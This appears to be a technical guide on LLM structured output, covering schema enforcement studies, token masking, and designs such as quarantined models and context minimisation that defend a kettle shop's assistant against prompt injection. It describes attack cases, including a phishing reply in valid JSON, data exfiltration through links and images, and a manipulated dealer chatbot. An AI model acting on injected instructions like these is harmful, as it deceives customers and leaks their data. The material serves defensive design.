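Wrong records lose the shop money if they get through and take up staff time if they're caught, so it matters whether forcing a model to follow a schema makes it wrong more often. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much quality a model loses when it must answer in a set format instead of freely, partly because they measured different things.

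### Early evidence and an objection

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models reasoning and classification tasks and compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. On the reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally led to worse results. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% on the school-level maths problems of GSM8K when the prompt requested JSON without specifying a schema, and 49.3% when it specified one. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% either way. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free answers, and it clearly improved Gemini's choice of a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The researchers suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced errors.

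The order of the fields caused some of the losses. On a puzzle whose answer is the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning. Since a model generates text from left to right, the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts didn't match. In the data he examined, the JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or showing the schema. When he reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, enforcement raised the scores slightly, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K and from 73% to 77% on the letter puzzle. The puzzle's test set has only 150 questions, so the four-point gain is six questions, which is weak evidence of a benefit. But the original chart put JSON mode below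 10% on the same puzzle, and a bad prompt explains a drop that large much better than the format does.

Kurt also scored one set of recorded answers in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with a language model as the grader, and 61% with a looser pattern. Those differences are larger than most format effects researchers have since reported, so the scoring method can determine a study's result.

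In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) found the rebuttal compelling for Llama 3 8B but still concluded that formats can hurt performance. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's true schema enforcement. With enforcement on, the model scored 2.9 points lower than with free answers on GSM8K, 1.1 points lower on a task about shuffled objects, and 3.0 points higher on the letter puzzle.

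### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A format can affect the answer through the prompt, where the request changes how the model sets out its work, and through the engine, which blocks tokens as the model writes. Lee and colleagues separated these effects by running the same prompts with and without enforcement. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting documents).

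Six of the models had downloadable weights. Testing these six on three tasks and four formats, with enforcement on and off, gave 144 comparisons with free-form answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in 4. On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Adding schema descriptions and worked examples to the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

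The structured answers were usually shorter than the free ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one where the format had changed the length of their response the most. This suggests that the models shortened their reasoning to fit the format, although Lee and colleagues didn't test that directly.

The four closed models did much better with JSON. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the provider enforced the format. The last row shows one of them with enforced XML.

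| Model and format | Science | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, JSON | −1.5 | +0.7 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, JSON | −2.0 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, JSON | +1.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, JSON | +0.5 | +4.7 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, XML | −16.2 | −59.4 | −24.6 |

Of the four models, only GPT-5 nano, the oldest, lost much accuracy with JSON. The template seems to have helped GPT-5.4 nano and Grok work through the clues in the logic puzzles more reliably.

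GPT-5.4 nano did badly under every enforced format except JSON. In maths it lost 59.4 points with XML and 28.7 with LaTeX. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem, and never did the calculation. Without enforcement, it lost less than three points in maths with the same formats. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. A developer who uses a hosted model should therefore choose JSON unless tests show that another format works as well.

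These tasks are much harder than sorting customer emails. Lee and colleagues expect that simple extraction may suffer less.

### Why blocking wrong tokens can help

Nguyen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion: enforcement consistently matched or beat free decoding. They tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, giving each model the same prompt and target format with and without enforcement.

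Suppose the shop's model reads the kettle email and gives "refund", the correct category, a probability of 0.55, the other three categories a combined 0.25, and text that fits no category 0.20. Enforcing the schema blocks that text and leaves a total of 0.80, so the probability of "refund" rises to 0.55 / 0.80, or about 0.69. The probability of a wrong category also rises, from 0.25 to 0.31, but the chance of a wrong or unusable output falls from 0.45 to 0.31.

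This division happens once for each token in the answer. Nguyen and colleagues proved that it never lowers the probability of the right answer, and that it raises that probability if the engine blocks even one token the model might have chosen along the way.

The proof holds only if the schema allows the right answer in the words the model would use. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by prompting four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Enforcing those two labels did not change accuracy, except for a 0.2-point gain in one model. When the engine instead blocked them and allowed only synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Critical", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The shop should therefore use the same category names in its prompt and its schema.

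Enforcing the bare format often changed nothing, because the models already followed it. Most of the consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers. In the letter puzzle, for example, the answer must have exactly four letters. One model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With a schema that required four letters, it wrote "oyaa". The four-letter rule raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 17.4 points, from 53.6% to 71.0%, the study's largest gain from this kind of rule. A model with 27 billion parameters gained one point from the same rule, because it rarely made such mistakes.

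The shop could also require order numbers to have four digits, which might keep the model from dropping a digit. But if the customer wrote only three digits, the rule would make the model invent a fourth. Nguyen and colleagues' puzzles always had a right answer, so the gains they measured aren't evidence about emails with missing information.

### How far the two studies conflict

Nguyen and colleagues also found that models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON, and they support the other studies' view that the prompt causes most of the loss.

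The biggest difference is in the scoring. Lee and colleagues accepted a correct answer even if it broke the format, but Nguyen and colleagues marked any answer that their program couldn't parse as wrong. Under the second rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when the prompt requested JSON without enforcement, and 86.7% with enforcement. The gap came from formatting, since the program could parse almost none of the unenforced answers. One common failure in the study was correct JSON inside a Markdown code block.

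The strict rule is more accurate for the shop, because its payment code can't use a record it can't read. A developer whose code already strips off code blocks and repairs small errors will gain much less from enforcement than Nguyen and colleagues report.

The proof doesn't rule out the 1.6-point loss from enforcement in Lee and colleagues' tests, because it holds the model's reasoning fixed and applies enforcement only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues enforced the schema on the whole record, including the reasoning field, so blocking a token could change the reasoning that followed. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraints on reasoning can help or hurt. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually improved their results, but it lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

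### Spare capacity

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) proposes that a schema lowers some models' accuracy more than others' because they have less capacity to spare after handling the task itself. On 100 hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with a long JSON schema and 89.3% with free-form answers. With the schema, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. On GSM8K, which was easy for all the models, JSON changed no score by more than four points.

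Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which it reached on 49% of its answers. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score back to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so something else must explain its loss. Fan thinks that keeping track of brackets, field order and types competes with the reasoning.

Haiku lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' maths tests, but they allowed 8,192 tokens and used a short schema. Fan also varied the length of the schema:

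| Required output | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with the answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with one reasoning field | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with structured steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Long nested schema | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

A single field for reasoning did not measurably hurt these models, but the long schema hurt all three. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the schema had room only for the answer, because the model then skipped the reasoning. Accuracy also fell sharply when Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer as a tool call. The model wrote only the values for the call, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% when it could answer freely. This result matters for agents because many of them request every action through a tool call.

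The evidence that strong models keep their accuracy is less solid. Sonnet scored 93% on Fan's original long-schema test, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated it. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which is possible but unconfirmed. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on very hard competition problems, but that is a net loss of seven problems out of 133 and could be chance. Fan also tested only requests for a format, not constrained decoding.

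*The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes a similar argument about models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, for which following the schema can take up a significant share of their capacity. It treats wrong answers that fit the schema as a greater concern than broken JSON. The shop's record is short and the task is easy, so even a cheap model should have capacity to spare. A small model might not if it had to use four pages of conditions to decide whether a guarantee covered a fault.

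### How masking shifts the odds

The calculation for "refund" leaves out a side effect of blocking tokens one at a time. The engine checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce that output. A token's probability can therefore include the probability of outputs that aren't on the list.

Suppose a customer asks where to drop off a parcel she is sending back. The shop's model assigns the highest probability to "return", which isn't one of the four categories, and the best available category is "delivery". Suppose also that "return" and "refund" both begin with the token "re". The engine has to allow "re" because "refund" begins with it, but after that token it allows only "fund".

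| Output | Model's own probability | After masking | Correct share among allowed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| refund | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| delivery | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The last column shows the probabilities after removing "return" and rescaling the other two. Because "return" and "refund" start the same way, masking instead gives all the probability of "return" to "refund", an answer to which the model had given a low probability.

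*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that masked decoding guarantees valid output, but that its probabilities usually differ from the model's own probabilities restricted to valid outputs. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Parser Already Knows*, using strings of five binary digits. Their grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. The model gives these 17 strings equal probability, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then allows only 00000, so that string gets a probability of 1/2.

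This doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof. The right answer in the table, "delivery", has a probability of 0.30 with or without enforcement, so enforcement hasn't made the model less accurate. But without enforcement, the model would write "return" in 60 of 100 such cases, and the shop's code would reject it and pass the email to a person. Enforcement turns those 60 emails into valid refund records, so the code no longer catches the failure, which is a real drawback for a safety control.

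An exact correction would weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to finish a valid output, which takes too much computation to be practical. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, approximating it by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as plain masking. They trained a small add-on that estimates the correction from information the engine already holds about its position in the grammar. The add-on brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution, by a standard measure, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. They tested it on formal logic and database queries. It needs separate training for each grammar and model.

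A cheaper fix is for the shop to list the categories in the prompt, so that the model rarely starts a word that isn't among them. The shop can also add a "return" category or rename "refund" to "money back". Lee and colleagues found a small average loss from enforcement, which suggests that this distortion is seldom the main problem, though an average can hide the effect of a single badly named category.

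### Reasoning first, formatting second

Most of these losses occur when a model has to reason and follow a schema at the same time. Developers can remedy this by letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only to the result. They can do this in four ways.

The simplest way to let the model reason before it answers is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. However, Anthropic's service outputs required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If the reasoning field is optional and the answer field is required, the model answers before it reasons. Marking both as required fixes this, and asking for only a short explanation avoids refusals.

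A model with built-in thinking can do its reasoning in the thinking text, where the grammar doesn't apply. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open models, thinking significantly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

The developer can also make two calls, one that answers freely and one that puts the answer into the schema. This improved results in 42 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, which makes it the safer choice, but it roughly doubles token use. In Fan's tests, a single prompt that told the model to think first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

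Finally, a developer who runs the engine in-house can switch enforcement on partway through a response. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes this method, which Nguyen and colleagues also used. The model writes freely until it produces the marker that would normally end its answer. The engine then begins the record and enforces the schema from that point on. The switch adds only 5 to 20 tokens.

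The table shows how much the switch helped five of Nguyen and colleagues' models on the letter puzzle. Both columns report results with enforcement, and in the first column the model reasons inside a JSON field.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
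| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

The two weakest models could hardly do the task in JSON. The others did well with or without it, and one did slightly better when its reasoning was inside the JSON record.

Free reasoning reintroduces text that an attacker may have influenced. If the first call processes a customer's email, a prompt injection in that email can put instructions into the call's output, which then becomes input to the second call. Both calls should therefore be quarantined, with no power to act, and only the finished record should pass to the code that pays refunds. The application should discard the reasoning once the record is complete, as the web-masking system does. If a developer keeps it for debugging, it should not be passed to any other model, and staff should treat it as untrusted.

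### Delay and running costs

Compiling a new schema can take up to a few minutes on AWS, which then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours from its first use. Even a busy service may therefore have this delay about once a day. Anthropic counts the 24 hours from the last use, and stops compiling any schema that takes more than 180 seconds.

The shop won't notice a delay of a few minutes in sorting emails. Customers would notice it on a checkout page that waits for a model, so the page's developer should send a test request with the new schema before customers depend on it. An application that builds a different schema for every request incurs the delay each time, which is another reason to keep schemas fixed.

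Once the grammar is compiled, the delay depends on the engine. AWS says that requests with a stored grammar take about as long as ordinary ones. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) reports that current engines have substantially cut the overhead for grammars known in advance. But in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on GSM8K with constrained decoding as with plain prompting. These results can't be compared directly because the software and models differ, so anyone who runs an open model should time it on the actual schema.

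The constraint usually adds little to the token bill. Anthropic charges for the system prompt it adds to describe the format. Changing the schema invalidates the cached prompt for that conversation, so the next request costs more. But a short record uses fewer output tokens than a paragraph of prose.

If one call costs a fifth of a cent and the shop receives 1,000 emails a day, a second call for every email adds €2 a day, about the cost of a few minutes of a clerk's time. The added cost is higher for an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task. Web masking made the typical browsing task more expensive, and the typed channel greatly reduced the bug-fixing agent's utility.

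Schema enforcement also rules out some other features. Neither AWS nor Anthropic lets developers combine it with Claude's built-in citations, which link each statement to its source. A shop that wants its staff to see the customer's sentence about the lid must instead have the model return the sentence's number, then use code to look it up.

### Design and upkeep

Designing the schema and keeping it up to date may cost more than the model calls. The shop's developer needs to read a few hundred old emails to find out which categories customers need, decide what the code does with each category, and write a template for every reply. A chatbot that answers in its own words needs much less of this preparation.

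Providers also limit what a schema can contain. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields in a request and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as a number or an empty value. A large schema can reach these limits if it lets the model leave many fields empty. A "cannot tell" option in a fixed choice doesn't count towards either limit.

The list of categories goes out of date as the business changes. If the shop starts selling gift cards, questions about them will be classified as "other", and the only sign may be a slow rise in the number of emails staff sort by hand. To add a category, the developer has to change the prompt, the schema, the code that handles the record, the templates and the tests together. If the developer updates the schema but forgets the code, the model can return a category the code doesn't handle, and those emails go to staff only if the code fails safely.

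Changing the model can reduce accuracy even when the schema stays the same. With enforced XML and an identical prompt, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on Lee and colleagues' maths problems, while its successor, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 29.5%. Every record from the newer model could have been valid, in which case the usual monitoring for format errors would have missed the drop. The shop should keep a few hundred emails with known correct records and use them to test each change of model, schema or prompt before it goes live.

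## Chat, creative writing and summaries

The shop can sort its emails with a short record because its code needs only a few values. In many other applications, people want prose. A customer in a chat window expects an answer in sentences, a newsletter needs paragraphs, and a manager who asks what customers complained about this week needs more than a category and an amount. The schema for such an application has to include a free-text field, and the engine checks almost nothing about what that field contains.

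Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant, and the developer has the model answer in JSON:

```
{
  "reply": "Your refund has failed. To receive your €38, please confirm your card number at kettle-refunds.example."
}
```

This record fits its schema because the one required field is present and holds a string. The JSON wrapper helps a program find the text but doesn't restrict what the text says, so the engine would also accept an insult, another customer's address, a false claim that the kettle works on 110 volts, or a command meant for the next model that reads the reply.

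A length limit wouldn't help much, because the phishing message above has only about 100 characters. The shop's own code would also have to enforce the limit, because Anthropic's service doesn't support a maximum length for strings.

The developer might also add a yes/no field for whether the reply is safe to send. Like the review field in the shop's original record, it would give no protection against an attacker who controls the model. A schema can still constrain everything around the text, and how much that helps depends on the task.

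### Chat: keeping the reply apart from the action

Chat assistants often both answer questions and take actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, prices and assembly, and also files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. Only the actions change anything in the retailer's systems. They also suit a schema, because each has a name from a short list and needs only a few values.

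The kettle shop can therefore constrain the action and leave the reply free:

```
customer's message
   -> action: "track order", "start return", "ask staff" or "none"
      order number: four digits, or empty
                                  -> code checks both, then acts
   -> reply: free text            -> customer's screen only
```

With Anthropic's service, the developer can apply strict tool use to the actions and let the model write its reply as ordinary text. But a strict tool can still accept a wide range of values. In one of Anthropic's examples, a travel assistant's strict flight-search tool takes a date and a destination, and the destination can be any string. The developer still has to choose a narrow type for each value.

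The separation fails if any code acts on the reply. A script that cancelled an order whenever it found a sentence such as "I've cancelled order 5512" would give the free text control over orders again. The customer also needs evidence other than the reply, since the reply can include a false claim that a refund was issued. Code can display the true state beside the reply, taken directly from the payment system, for example "Order 5512: no refund issued".

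The harm a reply can do depends on who can influence it and who reads it. A customer who manipulates the assistant into writing a phishing message in her own chat window is usually the only person who reads it. The danger is greater when someone else's text enters the chat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could trick a customer into pasting a malicious prompt that makes the chatbot look up her data and send it out through a link or an image. Retrieved text can do similar damage, as the phishing message in Bunq's banking app showed. The researchers consider this risk low for the furniture retailer, but only because they assume its chatbot doesn't search product reviews.

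A manipulated reply can also embarrass the company. In a widely reported case from 2023, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite the coverage as an example of the bad press a single screenshot can cause. A schema on the dealer's ordering system could have kept the offer from becoming an order, but it would not have prevented the screenshot.

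One response is to have a classifier reject off-topic messages. The classifier makes a single decision about the whole message, so an attacker may get an unrelated request through by combining it with a genuine question about a sofa. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a stronger method, context minimisation, which removes the customer's words before any model writes the reply. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The first model call turns the message into a database query. The system then deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the query and its results. This removes the discount instruction, provided the query has typed fields that can't carry it.

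Context minimisation makes the assistant more likely to miss details in a customer's message. If a customer wanted to return a kettle because the handle broke and she burned her hand, the assistant would politely explain the return period and not mention the burn, unless the developer had included a field for injuries. This is tolerable for routine requests, although a template would do nearly as well and couldn't contain anything harmful. For complaints, it's probably better to let the model read the whole message and have staff check its draft.

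### Creative writing

When the shop asks a model to write its newsletter, a staff member usually provides the brief and the input contains no untrusted content. Injection is then hardly a concern, so a schema offers little protection, but it may make the writing worse.

Lee and colleagues, whose reasoning tests appear in the previous section, also gave five models 500 open-ended writing tasks. Each model wrote once in free prose and once directly in LaTeX, and GPT-5.2 scored the quality. In another version, the model wrote freely, then converted its text to LaTeX in a second call. The table shows the changes for four of the five models, in percentage points.

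| Model | Score for free prose | Written directly in LaTeX | Written freely, then converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.7 | −6.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.5 | −13.7 | −6.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 32.4 | −6.8 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 | −4.8 | −1.5 |

Formatting the text only after writing it removed nearly all of the loss for Qwen3 32B but well under half of it for SmolLM3. Letting the models think first had helped on reasoning tasks, but it did not eliminate the loss in writing. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B still lost 8.4 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX.

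Markup might lower a judge's scores, so Lee and colleagues also had the prose scored with the markup removed. They report no meaningful change and conclude that the writing itself was worse. That holds for most of the models, but for Qwen3 8B the loss shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1, so the markup may account for about a quarter of it.

These results are for LaTeX, which the prompt requested but no engine enforced. Lee and colleagues didn't test JSON on writing. The loss could well be smaller with JSON, because a single JSON field needs far less markup than a LaTeX document.

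Fixed formats may also make writing less varied. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts that each had many acceptable answers, such as naming a tree, a colour or a cheese. The models answered either with one plain word or with the word in a small JSON record. When the prompt was to pick a word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain answers and 64% of the JSON answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

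Across all 31 prompts, Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other models. The average fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58 when the prompt asked for JSON. Asking for XML had a similar effect, but asking for YAML or CSV had no significant effect. Nearly all of the drop came from the request, since enforcing the schema lowered the score by only another 0.03 bits on the 36 models whose providers supported it.

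This matters less for a single shop than it might seem from the headline figures, because the score compares models with one another. Parikh also measured how often a model repeated itself, and found that the share of distinct answers in four attempts fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. A shop that asks one model for ten slogans might therefore get nearly as much variety as before, though the slogans may be closer to those every other shop gets. Results for single-word answers also may not apply to stories. JSON did completely change some models' favourite answers. When asked for a colour 20 times in each format, Claude Fable 5 always named cerulean in JSON and never in chat.

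*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested longer texts, but varied the format of the input instead of the output. It compared a bare instruction with the same instruction inside a chat template, which adds markers that label each part of a conversation by speaker. Five small models each completed story openings ten times, and the researchers measured how much the ten versions differed in meaning. On all three story collections, every model wrote more varied stories without the template. Llama 3 8B's diversity score on one collection was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it.

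That supports the idea that formatting cues can narrow a model's writing, but it isn't evidence about schemas, and a developer who uses a hosted chat service usually can't remove the template. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) provides closer but limited evidence. It compared ten prompts for thinking up uses for things. The prompt with restrictive formatting instructions, such as a ban on titles and colons, produced significantly less varied ideas than the other nine. Only one prompt had such instructions, so its particular wording could explain the effect.

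The shop can avoid most of this uncertainty by having the model write the article with no format to follow. If the website stores articles as JSON, ordinary code can put the finished text into the record. If the record also needs a product number and a category, a second call can read the article and fill in those fields under a schema.

A schema can't catch a false claim in a newsletter, such as a ten-year guarantee on a kettle that doesn't have one. A newsletter appears perhaps once a week, so an editor can read each issue before it goes out. An application that writes stories on request for thousands of people has no such editor and depends on content filters.

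### Summaries of untrusted text

A summary has to be prose, and its source is often text that strangers wrote. The design with a quarantined and a privileged model can still protect the agent's actions. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise their top three emails and send the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service.

FIDES can use hidden variables to summarise emails for a user. The acting model has a quarantined model write the summary into a variable, then sends the variable to the user without seeing its contents, so no email can add a command or change the recipient. The summary needs no schema because the protection comes from keeping the text away from the acting model.

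The user still reads whatever the quarantined model wrote. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could contain instructions to produce an empty summary, and it could equally contain instructions to produce a false one. They mention a stricter policy that requires the message itself to come from trusted data. That policy would block every summary of an email from an outsider, whether or not the summary had been manipulated.

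FIDES's success on the AgentDojo benchmark doesn't show that it prevents this harm. With policy checks on, the benchmark's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES and 14 against the version with hidden variables only. The researchers inspected these cases and counted none as real injections. One of their three reasons for discounting a case was that the attack had altered some text without changing the agent's course of action or breaching confidentiality. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop attackers from hijacking the agent, but a manager who acts on a false summary has still been deceived. The policies in the test also checked only the agent's tool calls, on the assumption that answers to the user were harmless.

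As with typed retrieval, the shop can limit the damage by summarizing each email in a separate call, so that an attacker can distort only the summary of his own email. Code can then print the sender's address above each summary. But because no call includes all the emails, no summary will mention that three customers have reported the same broken handle. Code can count such reports if there is also a typed record for each email, with the product and the kind of fault. The manager then gets a reliable count, along with summaries that call for more caution.

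A summary can also reach people who shouldn't see what it contains. FIDES can label each piece of data with the people allowed to read it. Anything derived from several pieces can then go only to people allowed to read all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla can receive a summary of both. Code enforces this rule by checking the labels, so it works whatever the summary says.

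Even a summary that goes to the right person can leak data through links and images. A web address can contain text, including private details from the user's other emails if the quarantined model has access to them. When an application displays an image, it normally requests the image's address automatically, which sends any details in it to whoever runs the server. Clicking a link does the same. For this reason, one policy in Costa and colleagues' tests let an agent that had read untrusted text send Slack messages only if they contained no web addresses and broke no confidentiality rule.

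### Text that a user approves

In the summary example, the acting model never needs the content of the text, but some tasks require it. Nikolić and colleagues tested their masked browsing agent on 41 kinds of everyday task on GitLab. When limited to typed answers, agents marked four of them as unsolvable. Three required the names or email address of a project's top contributors, and the fourth required the contents of a file in which the agent had to change a title.

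For these cases the researchers added a fallback. Once an agent declares a task unsolvable, it may request a free-text answer from the quarantined model. The user sees the agent's question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer. The agent receives the text only after the user approves it. With this fallback, the agents solved as many tasks as they did without any defence.

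The fallback is safe only if users don't approve malicious text. Nikolić and colleagues state this assumption but didn't test it, because the GitLab tasks contained no attacks. The tasks would also have made malicious text fairly easy to spot, since someone who expects a person's name would probably notice an instruction for the agent to delete a project.

A plausible wrong answer is much harder to spot. A user who asks for a contributor's email address doesn't know it, and an attacker's address looks like any other. Seeing the source helps only if the attacker didn't write it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing text is harder still through a voice assistant.

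Frequent requests make this worse, as with the clerk who confirms hundreds of refunds a day, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against reducing the load by exempting messages that seem safe, such as emails to coworkers. An attacker may want to have such an email sent, for example to ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action.

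The one real advantage of Nikolić and colleagues' fallback here is that requests for approval are rare, because the agent has to try typed questions first and most tasks never reach free text. Code can make the remaining decisions easier by deleting invisible characters, rejecting answers that are too long for a name, and comparing a name with a trusted list where one exists.

The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, an alternative: letting the agent read the untrusted text and then taking away some of its powers. For example, a browsing agent might no longer be able to leave the page. At the shop, an assistant that had read a full complaint could draft a reply for staff but not start a refund. This seems the better default when a task needs long passages of text, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a well-disguised lie.

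### Controls on the prose people see

Since the schema can't restrict free text, the application has to control how it displays that text. The most reliable measure is to show model-written text as plain text, with no images or clickable links. This prevents images from leaking data automatically, and code can enforce it completely.

A schema is also useful for the links that customers need. The model can choose "returns page", "order status" or "none" in a separate field, and code then adds the correct address below the reply. If the model has to write links itself, the code should accept only addresses that exactly match an entry on a list. A reply can still tell the customer to type in an address or call a phone number, so the phishing message at the start of this section would be less convenient to follow but could still do harm. The shop could also hold back any reply that contains an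 unknown address or phone number.

The shop needs a content filter to catch harm that lies in the meaning of the text. This is usually a second model that reads each reply and blocks abuse, fraud or personal data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attack then has to work on two models instead of one, which is harder but not impossible. Ordinary code can also reliably search the reply for exact strings that should never appear, such as an internal password, but it will miss a password that the model has spelled backwards.

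These checks slow the conversation down. A chat window normally shows words as the model produces them, but code can't check a link until it has the whole address, and a filter may need the whole reply. Wrapping the reply in JSON causes a similar delay, since Anthropic tells developers to collect the complete response before parsing it. A few seconds' wait is acceptable for a question about a refund, but less so in a long conversation.

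Source citations help the reader but don't restrict the model. In the experiments on AI advice described earlier, people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources. A citation shows where a statement came from but doesn't establish that it's true, and an accurate citation of a hostile review is still misleading. The shop should therefore label each source as it does in typed retrieval, for example as the manual or a customer review.

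As of October 2026, Anthropic's service still can't combine citations with JSON output. The citation feature inserts blocks between stretches of text, and a strict JSON schema doesn't allow them. Anthropic lists this conflict for JSON output but not for strict tool use. A chat assistant that writes its replies as ordinary text and uses a schema only for its actions can therefore probably keep its citations, though developers should test the combination first. If an application needs both a JSON record and a cited answer, it can make a separate call for each.

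## Deciding whether the control is worth its cost

A developer can settle many cases by answering five questions before estimating any costs. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

```
1. Does the output trigger an action or feed another model?
     No:  use a schema only if a program has to read the output.
2. Does the model read untrusted content?
     No:  one model, a plain schema and ordinary checks are enough.
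3. Can the developer list or bound every output the application needs?
     No:  constrain the actions and protect the free text in other ways.
4. What is the worst output that the schema still allows?
     Too harmful:  narrow the field or have code supply the value.
5. Would a cheaper control do as much?
     Yes: use that instead.
     No:  compare the yearly cost with the losses it would prevent.
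```

Many applications take more actions than their developers realise. Updating a customer record is an action, and so is loading an image from an address that the model wrote. Output also reaches another model if staff paste it into a second assistant. If the application only shows text to the person who asked for it, a schema may make the output easier to handle but adds little safety.

To check for untrusted content, the developer should list every piece of text in the model's input and identify who can write it. Names are easy to miss. In the file-sorting assistant of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for example, an attacker may control the filenames. In a public chatbot, the users' own messages also count as untrusted, because the users are strangers. If no outsider can write any of the input, the application doesn't need a typed channel, though a schema may still catch accidental errors.

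The best way to test whether the developer can list the outputs is to try old cases. The shop's developer could take 100 past emails and fill in the proposed record for each by hand. If five don't fit, staff will have to deal with about 5% of future emails, and their time is part of the control's cost. Some tasks that seem to need prose only require the model to choose from a list. For example, OpenAI's developer guide *Safety best practices* suggests sending a customer the best-matching existing support article instead of a newly written answer.

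### The worst output the schema allows

Even a narrow schema can permit a harmful action. To find such actions, the developer should fill every field with the most harmful value the schema accepts, follow that record through the code, and work out how many times the resulting action could happen before anyone noticed.

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts department receives invoices by email, and a model returns the invoice number, the amount and the bank account to pay. At worst, a valid record would cause the department to pay the largest permitted amount to a thief. If the model can only choose from a list of existing suppliers and code looks up the account, as in *Trident*, the worst outcome is that the department pays a real supplier money it isn't owed, which it can ask for back. Both schemas would block a request to delete files, so a developer who looked only at what they block would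 miss this difference.

Some wrong outputs are tolerable because the attacker gains nothing from them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds files containing this month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can make the model answer "yes", but its author could have got the same result by using a real invoice instead.

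If the worst record the schema allows is too harmful, and the developer can neither narrow the field nor look up the value, the schema does not protect against that harm, so the developer can't count preventing it as a reason to use the schema.

### The break-even rule

A control pays for itself if the losses it prevents in a year exceed what it costs in a year:

```
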